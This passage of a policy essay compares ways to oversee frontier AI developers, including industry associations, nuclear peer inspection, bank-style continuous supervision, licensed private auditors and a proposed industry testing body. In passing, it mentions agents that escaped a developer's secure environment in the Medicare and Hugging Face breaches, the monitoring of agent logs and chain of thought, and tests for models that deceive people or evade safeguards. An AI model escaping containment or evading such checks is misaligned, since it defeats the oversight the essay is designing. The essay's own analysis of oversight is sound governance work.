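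Reiss and Tai disagree about how friendly a regulator should be. Reiss expects firms to tell more to an agency that already sympathises with them, while Tai expects more from firms that face an unwelcome rule and believe they can soften it. Each may be right about a different kind of information. An airline admits a fault when officials have promised not to use the admission against it, but it pays for research when officials would otherwise act against its interests. A government that wanted both kinds of information from AI developers could promise leniency for breaches they report promptly, and still open negotiations over safety rules with a demanding draft.

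### What a firm gives, gets and can lose

Members of a trade association pay dues, lend their experts and tell one another about failures. In return, each helps to write shared standards and learns from accidents at other firms. Members can judge one another's excuses better than officials can, because they do the same work. They have a motive to do so when one firm's accident would bring suspicion or new laws on all of them. If a firm ignores the standards, the other members can complain and eventually expel it. Expulsion hurts more if insurers charge non-members more or officials consult only the association. If outsiders take no notice, expulsion can leave the firm better off, because it no longer pays dues.

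An association's own rules affect which members it listens to. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, studied American business associations through their tax filings, bylaws and lobbying records. Of the 112 associations whose governing documents they obtained, about three-quarters gave regular members an equal vote, 10% tied votes to size or payments, and 6% gave no vote to members outside the board. But of about 1,000 associations with data on dues, 87% charged some members more than others. Publicly traded firms with a seat on an association's board typically had more than eight times the assets of other firms in their industry.

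Egerod and colleagues also tested whether board members change what an association does. They compared associations before and after a company that lobbies the federal government joined the board. The associations became more likely to lobby too, but mainly where some of the same companies stayed on the board for years. The measure is coarse because it records only whether an association lobbies, not what it lobbies for. Still, the result suggests that officials who rely on an association should find out who pays for it and how often its leaders change.

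Associations can also expel members for reasons unrelated to standards. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of large American financial companies, restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven firms that had done nothing wrong had to leave because the remaining members wanted a narrower membership. One of them was the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman.

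An advisory seat lets a firm influence a rule early. An agency invites the firm's specialists onto a committee or drafting group, where they explain how the technology works and which measures are practical. In return, they see the draft rule while officials can still change it easily. A firm that loses its seat leaves its rivals to write the rule around their own methods. For example, if one developer monitors its agents with a second AI model and the others use human reviewers, a committee without that developer may recommend human review for everyone.

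Rivalry between firms helps officials, because a competitor can contradict a false statement that officials would have missed. This protection fails when all the firms benefit from staying silent. Tai describes a negotiation over an EPA rule in which an official knew that industry was deliberately avoiding an important issue about equipment leaks.

Access to officials is the least formal channel. The firm describes its problems frankly, and officials hear its case before they decide. Research that Tai cites found that lobbyists expect their reputations to suffer if they ever mislead an official. The threat of losing access works much better on established firms than on firms that are running out of money. Suppose access is worth $5 million a year to a developer that expects to need it for ten years, or $50 million in all. A lie that saves the developer $10 million does not pay if officials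 have more than a one in five chance of noticing. If the developer expects to run out of money within two years, access is worth at most $10 million, and the same lie pays even when officials will probably find out.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The best working example of governing by association is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter's panel on the accident recommended such a body, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts, and the utilities founded INPO the same year. They pay for it, and their executives sit on its board. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator,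 describes it as an unusual step for the utilities to give an organization they oversee the authority to press any one of them to change.

A team of about 20 people visits each plant, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Some are full-time inspectors, and others are experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They watch the plant's staff at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The industry helps develop these standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. The team reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from one (the best) to four. When a presidential commission studied INPO after the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, these visits covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

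INPO does not publish its grades, but at its annual conference for industry leaders it shows the chief executives a ranking from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive ranked near the bottom cannot credibly claim that the inspectors misunderstood how a nuclear plant works, because the others in the room know how one works too.

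Nuclear executives care about one another's plants because they expect to share the consequences of an accident. Rees named his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil-spill commission similarly wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers.

The executives also have financial reasons. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. INPO's assessments also affect insurance rates. James Ellis, INPO's president at the time of the oil-spill inquiry, listed this among the reasons INPO works. Membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the federal regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get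 insurance.

INPO's president and its chairman emeritus told the oil-spill commission that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry's safety and performance, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They were praising their own organisation, but Rees also credited INPO with transforming safety standards and management across the industry. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says its oversight goes "well beyond what the NRC does". INPO keeps its grades secret, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

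American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in the early 1980s, but INPO is not the only reason. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities closed some of their weaker plants. Two decades of peer inspection did not stop the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio from running until 2002 with a reactor lid that acid had eaten almost through. Nobody has seen how INPO would perform without a regulator that can close a plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil-spill commission, said that any similar body for the oil industry would supplement strong federal regulation.

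INPO also has an easier task than an equivalent body for AI would. Many utilities sell power in separate regions, so one can teach another without losing customers, and good practice in running a reactor changes slowly. Even so, INPO has trouble reaching newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place acknowledged that INPO had little communication with some new reactor vendors, many of which are developing very small reactors.

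### The network around frontier developers

Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so sharing it could give away a commercial advantage. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI nevertheless founded an association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund the Forum and use it to develop common practices for testing and safeguards. In 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member finds a way around a model's safeguards, the others can check their own models before criminals learn of it.

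A member that kept its discoveries to itself could lose these warnings. One that left would lose its say over the common practices but little else, because the Forum publishes many of its technical reports and a developer outside it can still buy insurance and sell its models. The Forum does not inspect its members or rank them in front of their peers, so a member that neglects the common practices risks little unless an employee or an accident exposes it. The Forum would also find it hard to expel a member, because it has so few that it would lose a large share of its funding and of the industry it represents.

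In the EU, developers had something closer to an advisory seat. The AI Act provides for a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Independent experts wrote the code, circulated successive drafts to nearly 1,000 participants, including companies and campaign groups, and held separate workshops with developers. The final code appeared in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

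A signatory that abandons the code loses a convenient way to show that it is obeying the law. Companies outside the code remain subject to the act and its fines, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information because they must prove compliance by other means. This arrangement resembles Tai's approach, because the duties already existed and developers had good reason to supply the detail that would make them workable. But developers did not have to commit themselves before taking part, so a company could help draft the code, win changes and then decline to sign.

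Testing agreements let the government examine unreleased models and, in return, give developers access to officials who understand the models and can discuss the results. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models with developers' consent. Developers get a second opinion from specialists, some of whom may know classified details of weapons or cyberattacks, and can fix weaknesses before the public finds them.

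A developer that ended its agreement would lose this help and some of the officials' trust, but it could still release its models, because neither institute can block a release. The institutes may have more to lose, since without developers' consent they would have few unreleased models to test. That gives them a reason to word their criticisms gently.

President Donald Trump signed the White House accord, a public pledge, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, NDTV Profit reported that month. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company makes four commitments. It promises to build "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and to give an internal team the power to implement them. It also promises to hire an external auditor to assess whether it has done both, and to have an independent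 committee of its board oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. Cato welcomes the flexibility of letting companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence.

The Federal Trade Commission could act against a signatory that breaks its word, because it has power over companies that deceive the public. Some of the promises would be easy to enforce this way, since an official can easily check whether a company has an auditor or a board committee. But Cato notes that the accord leaves open who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

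The accord also lists no penalties. Cato worries that the government could therefore impose severe ones with little justification, such as export controls that effectively ban a model from the market. A company that does not know what penalty it faces may behave more cautiously, but it may also work harder to please the president than to control its models. Developers that did not sign have made no promise for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce. The large developers agreed to the terms without the smaller ones, although courts might later treat those terms as the standard for the whole industry.

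## The case for continuous supervision by expert officials

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are in regular contact with developers but cannot compel them to hand over information. Regulators with legal powers can, but they often don't know what to ask for. Supervision gives one group of officials both regular contact and legal powers. They have a legal right to a company's non-public information, exercise that right throughout the year, and decide for themselves how to respond to what they find. Governments already supervise large banks and nuclear plants this way, and Wills argues that they should do the same with frontier AI developers.

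### Why Wills wants supervisors

Wills begins by arguing that frontier AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be outdated, and that many of its gravest risks are still speculative, so strict rules might sacrifice real benefits to prevent harms that never come. But a government that waits may learn of a dangerous ability only after the developer has released the model or started using it internally.

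Continuous supervision would let expert officials look inside technology companies now and decide later how much to restrict them. By reading documents, questioning staff and sitting in on meetings, officials would learn which risks are real. They would have the discretion to act on what they learn without waiting for a new rule. They might begin with informal advice, then require a change, and delay a launch only if the company does not respond. Companies would have a reason to be open, because officials could be more lenient with those that are.

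Under his proposal, a legislature would require companies to accept supervision before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. At first the officials would mostly collect reports on safety measures and test results, and share good practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, order modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence.

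This eases the circular problem that Kwon and Casper identified. To establish their authority, officials would need to know only that a company trains models on a very large scale, which is hard to hide because it takes an enormous data centre. They could then ask about everything the company builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If a developer assesses a system in January and retrains it every day through February, its supervisor can ask what has changed without having to decide whether the system has legally become a new model.

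Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He sets out these conditions in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the proposal, and thinks frontier AI meets them. But the European and American statutes are so new that it is hard to show nothing else would work. Whether supervision would work depends heavily on whether governments can hire people who understand what they are supervising.

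A supervisor also needs a standard to enforce. American bank supervisors can act against "unsafe or unsound" practices even when a bank has broken no specific rule. Without a similarly broad duty in an AI statute, officials could discover that a developer was being reckless and have no legal grounds to stop it.

If supervision helps officials catch more misconduct, smaller fines are enough to deter it. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping safety tests. If officials detect and prove one breach in ten, the fine must exceed $500 million. If officials who follow the company all year detect and prove one in three, a fine above $150 million is enough.

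### Inside a bank and a nuclear plant

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe how their employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, supervised the largest financial companies in its district. In 2014 the bank assigned each company its own team of 8 to 21 people, and 12 on average. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a sudden shortage of cash, added the equivalent of another nine people per company on average. A senior officer led each team and dealt with the company's chief executive and board.

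Most of the work was routine. The teams received internal reports every day, week, month and quarter, and were particularly interested in those the bank had written for its own managers and directors, because these showed what the decision-makers knew. Nobody could read them all closely, so the teams mainly looked for changes. They also met managers at many levels, sometimes with no agenda, and asked how they had become comfortable with a recent decision. They often asked several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem even when the official only partly understands the subject.

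When something looked wrong, a team could ask for extra data or test individual transactions. It could also open a formal examination, with advance notice to the bank, written questions and a final report. Examinations took longer to start and finish, so teams often preferred the informal methods. Some reviews covered the same topic at several banks at once, which made it easier to spot a bank that differed from the others. Each team made an annual work plan, which it did not show the bank.

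The officials seldom needed their strongest powers. Between January 2011 and November 2014 they issued about 1,340 "matters requiring attention" (written demands that a bank fix a problem within a reasonable time) and about 160 demands for immediate action. Only about 40 cases went further, to a confidential agreement or a formal action such as a cease and desist order. But banks were slow to fix the problems, taking 1.4 years on average to satisfy the ordinary demands that were closed. Another 660 were still open after an average of 1.7 years, long enough for a frontier developer to release several models.

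The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, traditionally at least two at most sites. These resident inspectors visit the control room, watch maintenance and safety tests, and read the problem reports that plant staff file. Specialists from regional offices carry out deeper inspections. Working on site lets a resident inspector see a leaking valve or a poorly run shift for herself.

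Bank supervisors have less need to work on site because they can read a bank's records from elsewhere. The New York teams spent about 90% of their hours at the banks in the decade before 2014, but about 55% that year. The Federal Reserve was moving them back to its own offices, partly so that they would share more with colleagues and think more independently. Most of the evidence about an AI model is also digital, so a developer's supervisors could probably do much of their work from a government office.

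### What officials would see at a frontier developer

A supervisor could adapt each stage of bank oversight to an AI company.

| | At a large bank | At a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | Earnings, losses, available cash, papers for the board | Computing power used, safety test results including failed runs, alerts from systems that monitor agents, papers for release decisions |
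| Regular meetings | Chief executive, finance staff, heads of business lines, internal auditors | Chief executive, safety and security staff, engineers who run training, managers who approve internal use |
| Unscheduled questions | Why has this type of lending grown so fast? | Which new tools did the in-house model get this month, and who agreed to it? |
| Deep examinations | Checking a sample of transactions against the bank's own policy | Repeating a surprising test, reading agents' logs, comparing the safety framework with what staff did |
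| Escalation | Written demand, confidential agreement, public order, limits on growth | Written demand, order to improve safeguards, delayed release, suspension of internal use, loss of licence |

Officials would want to see whatever the developer's safety staff rely on. For an agent, this includes the log of its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Officials would also need to test the helpful-only version of a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The developer could remove customers' names from any conversations it handed over.

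The Medicare breach shows what a supervisor might add to a duty to disclose. Suppose an official had asked OpenAI in June how it checked what its agents did during training. The company had not searched the run in which the breach occurred, so an honest answer would have revealed a weakness in its monitoring, even though neither side knew of the breach. The official could then have ordered a search.

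But she would have had to order the right one. A random sample of a million runs out of a billion would have had a one in a thousand chance of including any particular run. Finding the breach would have taken an automated search of all the logs for signs of intrusion, and an official would need enough technical knowledge to insist on that.

### Does closer attention make firms safer?

Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's regional structure. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district. A bank with $40 billion in assets might be the third largest in one district but only the fifteenth largest in another, and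 supervisors would spend more time on it in the first.

A district's five largest banks received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size elsewhere, according to an early account of the research in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. In the published study, Hirtle and colleagues found that the more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for Wills, who wants oversight that reduces risk without stifling the industry.

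But nobody assigned the banks at random, and a district's most prominent bank may be more cautious for other reasons. The study also compares more supervision with less, not with none, and its authors worked for an institution that supervises banks. Long records of defaults help bank examiners tell a risky loan from a safe one, but no one has a comparable record for frontier models.

Evidence on discretion itself comes from a study of factory pollution in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing where to send its staff. Each inspection team consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

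Doubling the number of inspections made the plants only slightly more compliant. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, because the extra visits were random and found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. They then modeled how the regulator picks its targets. Half of the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those that officials thought dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with this model, inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

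The threefold figure therefore comes from a simulation, though one based on experimental data. It also concerns discretion over where to look, which is easier to defend than discretion over whom to punish. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a supervisor hardly needs to choose among companies, but she must choose which of the thousands of tests, documents and training runs inside each one to examine. The Indian officials chose fairly well despite poor information about pollution, and the study found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. An AI supervisor likewise needs both the freedom to follow a suspicion and good data to base it on.

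### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also collect the right information but fail to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

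In the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first but also its supervisors. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank collapsed before they did. They were also still preparing a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that is one of the stronger steps short of a public order.

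Barr found several reasons for the delay. Supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before they acted. Barr traced this partly to policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the charge. Resources were also tight, since the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

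Officials who are free to choose a proportionate response are also free to keep waiting, which is usually easier than confronting a successful company. A legislature could set a time limit, after which an unresolved finding automatically leads to a stronger measure unless a senior official explains in writing why it should not. Congress's 1984 deadlines for hazardous-waste rules worked in a similar way. For AI, the limit would have to be much shorter than the year or more that banks typically take to fix a problem.

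### Hiring people who understand the models

If a government staffed AI supervision at the New York Fed's 2014 level of about 21 people per company, it would need about 105 people for five developers. That is few compared with banking, where the Federal Reserve had about 4,500 supervisory staff in 2015, according to Lucca and Townsend. The difficulty would be finding people with the right skills who will accept a government salary.

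Britain has come closest. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers and policy specialists, and only some worked on overseeing the most capable models. The American institute has had far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025.

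Developers pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of about 4,000. The top British package was worth roughly an eighth of that average.

Some experts accept the difference in pay. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute. Wills thinks governments can attract talented people by offering them the chance to serve the public and the authority to make decisions. The British institute can offer public service but little authority, so a supervisor with the power to delay a release might find it easier to recruit. However, a few well-known recruits do not show that a government could fill a hundred posts and keep them filled.

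A special pay scale would help most in recruiting people who would take a large pay cut but not a ruinous one. American bank regulators already set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale. If each of the 105 AI supervisors cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, the total would be $52.5 million, or $10.5 million for each of the five developers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours.

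Developers could pay that sum through a compulsory fee, which is how American banks and nuclear operators fund much of their oversight. A fee protects the budget from legislators who lose interest, but it doesn't lift a legal limit on salaries. The fee also gives officials a reason to worry about losing a company that provides a fifth of their funding. The legislature could reduce that pressure by setting the fee in law and guaranteeing the budget if a developer leaves or closes.

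Secondment, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, is faster than building a permanent workforce. An engineer from a developer would arrive with current knowledge that no civil servant has. But she would expect to return to her company, and might see its rivals' secrets in the meantime. Governments could borrow specialists from universities for work on individual companies and use developers' staff only to teach officials how the technology works. Permanent officials would still have to make the decisions, or the government would lose knowledge each time a group of seconded staff left.

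### Keeping supervisors in check

Officials who work with one company for years may come to see its problems as it does, a form of regulatory capture that needs no bribe or job offer. The Federal Reserve therefore limits a senior officer's time with one institution to five years, except in special circumstances. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the average in New York was only about 2.3 years at the largest firms. Frequent rotation brings in people who do not share the team's assumptions, but it also removes officials soon after they have learned how the company works. In AI, an official who moves to a rival's team still knows the first company's secrets, so confidentiality rules must continue to apply to her.

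Some regulators also make officials wait before taking a job at a company they have supervised. This removes one reason to be lenient, but it closes off the best-paid next job for the specialists whom governments struggle to recruit. A government could pay officials during the waiting period, or apply the restriction only to companies they had worked on recently.

Second reviews guard against supervisors who are too lenient or hold a grudge. A committee from across the Federal Reserve approves the ratings of the largest firms, usually all at the same time, so that no team can apply its own standard unnoticed. But reviewers can only resolve disagreements they hear about. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a Federal Reserve review of its oversight of large institutions found that staff had no formal process for raising dissenting views and that practices were inconsistent between its regional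 banks. The Federal Reserve responded by setting minimum standards for how teams operate and document their work.

Companies also need protection from officials who are arbitrary or overzealous. *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* describes bank supervision as an unusual practice that fits uneasily with American administrative law. A court can check whether a bank missed a deadline more easily than it can check an official's judgement that the bank is unsafe. At a minimum, a developer should get written reasons for an order and a chance to appeal. But if every appeal suspended the order, the developer could keep using a dangerous model until the appeal was decided. An order could instead take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless officials justified it to an independent panel.

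Wills warns that supervision may spread into areas that other regulators handle better. A statute can limit this by listing the severe risks that supervisors may address. Wills also warns that officials with access to developers' secrets will attract hackers. Officials could limit this danger by examining model weights only on the developer's own machines and taking no copies. They would still hold sensitive notes and test results, so their systems would need strong security.

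Secrecy also protects supervisors, sometimes more than it should. The public learned only after Silicon Valley Bank failed that it had 31 open findings. Supervisors of AI developers could regularly publish how many problems they had found, how serious these were and how long they had stayed open, without revealing technical details. Eisenbach and colleagues published totals of this kind for New York's largest financial companies without saying which company had received which demand. With only five developers, even totals might reveal more than the companies would like, but publishing them would let legislators see whether officials were acting on what they knew.

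## The case for private evaluators and an industry-funded regulator

Supporters of private evaluation think that a government that cannot match developers' salaries can still get the expertise it lacks by relying on outside evaluators. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already employ specialists who test frontier models, and these organisations are not bound by civil service pay scales. The government would set the goals and license the evaluators who check whether developers meet them.

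In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, argue that governments lack technical knowledge, while companies lack the public's authority to decide how much risk a society should accept. Private verifiers can supply the knowledge, but only a government can set a minimum that binds every developer, decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and withdraw a verifier's licence. For example, American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges by themselves, but private fire-safety codes are binding because state fire marshals adopt them into law.

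Supporters have to explain why a developer would submit to a test that may delay its best model, since it does not gain from the test in the way every railway gained from a common gauge. Some would reward developers that volunteer, and others would make testing compulsory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a single testing body that starts with volunteers and might later examine every frontier model released in the United States.

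### Certifiers that compete for developers

In a 2023 paper, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets," in which a government would license several private regulators in the same field. Each developer would have to choose one, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient. This competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better ways of checking. For example, one might write software that monitors a developer's agents all year instead of sending inspectors once a year.

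The danger is that the cheapest regulator may be the one that looks least closely. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular models, tried to guard against this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that volunteers for certification must meet them, and the body audits it once a year.

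In return, the developer gets protection from tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury or loss. Victims could no longer sue it over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection lapses if the developer behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it if the developer ignores the standards.

The commission can also revoke the licence of a private body that overlooks breaches. Every developer that the body certified then loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball expects this to keep developers away from a certifier with a reputation for leniency, because one client's disaster would leave all the others without protection.

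Whether a developer would leave a lenient certifier depends on how much its protection from lawsuits is worth. Suppose the certifier saves the developer $20 million a year, and there is a 5% chance each year that the certifier will lose its licence because of another client's accident. The developer should go elsewhere only if losing its protection would cost it more than $400 million. If it could find a new certifier within weeks, the loss would probably be much smaller. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If three of five frontier developers used the same certifier, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument, and says he designed it so that the commission would use it only for serious misconduct.

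Developers will volunteer for certification only if they fear lawsuits. A developer that faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment over customers' misuse should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on certification and the safety measures that come with it. If courts seldom hold developers liable for what their customers do, protection from these lawsuits is worth little and the developer won't seek certification. Ball accepts that firms will make this comparison, since he wants his system to compete with ordinary liability. He would also let legislators offer weaker protection, either by limiting it to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage or by presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio takes the second approach. They add that insurers could charge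 verified developers lower premiums, though insurers cannot price the risk until the law settles who is liable.

Ball's protection does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. His example is a system that escapes from a company's secure environment and injures outsiders, which is close to what happened in the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches a year later. A certified OpenAI would still have faced liability for both. This exclusion preserves a developer's reason to contain its agents, but it also means the reward for joining is unrelated to the type of accident that caused most of the alarm in 2026.

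The proposals also differ on who decides what is safe enough. Ball would leave standards to the private bodies and deny the commission any broad power to make rules, because he fears political interference. In Hadfield and Freedman's version, the government chooses the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of biological risk, and the verifiers only design and run the tests. This division of roles seems better suited to catastrophic risks. Competition can reveal the cheapest way to measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but it cannot determine how much help is tolerable, because most of the people at risk are not customers of the developer or the certifier.

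Private bodies, like governments, would recruit from the companies being certified, and the recruits might own shares in those companies. Ball suggests that legislators could make staff sell such shares, keep recent industry employees off the bodies' boards, or cap the proportion of staff who come from industry. Each measure would limit the private bodies' access to expertise, which is supposed to be their advantage over government.

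### Audits that the law requires

A careless developer with few assets has little to lose in court, so it may never volunteer for an audit. Illinois now requires audits under SB 315. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that this law goes slightly further than the disclosure laws in California and New York. But requiring developers to hire auditors achieves little if anyone can call themselves an auditor.

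California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the work. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

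Under the same order, state agencies considered whether California should make verification compulsory, with help from four outside experts, including Hadfield. Their report, which Newsom released on 18 November, recommends doing so. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests and assess large developers continuously through training, development and deployment. Developers would have to give verifiers sufficient access to their systems, and verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

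Under the report's proposal, the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacks independence or skill. The report also suggests that legislators consider having officials assign verifiers to developers, rather than letting companies choose their own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. If the state assigned the work, an auditor who annoyed one company would not have to worry about losing the next contract.

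Verifiers' findings would matter more because officials could act on them quickly. If the state had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model, it could order the developer to halt the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in October, by contrast, the government would have had to win in court first.

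Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries instead about companies that volunteer for tests as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both spoke to CalMatters for Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

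A statute can address much of Bauer-Kahan's worry by specifying how much an auditor sees and who receives the report, but it cannot make an engineer volunteer that a test was badly designed. The Californian plan relies on access and frequent contact to make up for this, so it would need many more auditors than yearly visits would. O'Shaughnessy's group warns that a proper audit draws on specialists in fields ranging from cybersecurity to mental health, and should examine the incentives inside a company as well as its models.

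The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and it returns on 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, says he expects a court challenge to be a bigger threat than an attempt by Congress to override it.

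### One testing body for the whole industry

A developer cannot shop for a lenient certifier if there is only one. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a developer-funded American standards body that would test frontier models before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

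The body would first set technical benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Developers would then voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before launch. Testers would look for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around safety measures. Independent experts would help design new tests as the technology changed. If the arrangement worked, the assessment could become mandatory before a frontier model's release in the United States, The Indian Express reports.

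Hassabis's model for an industry-funded regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its own members. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA charges members fees, writes rules for how they treat customers, inspects their books, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules.

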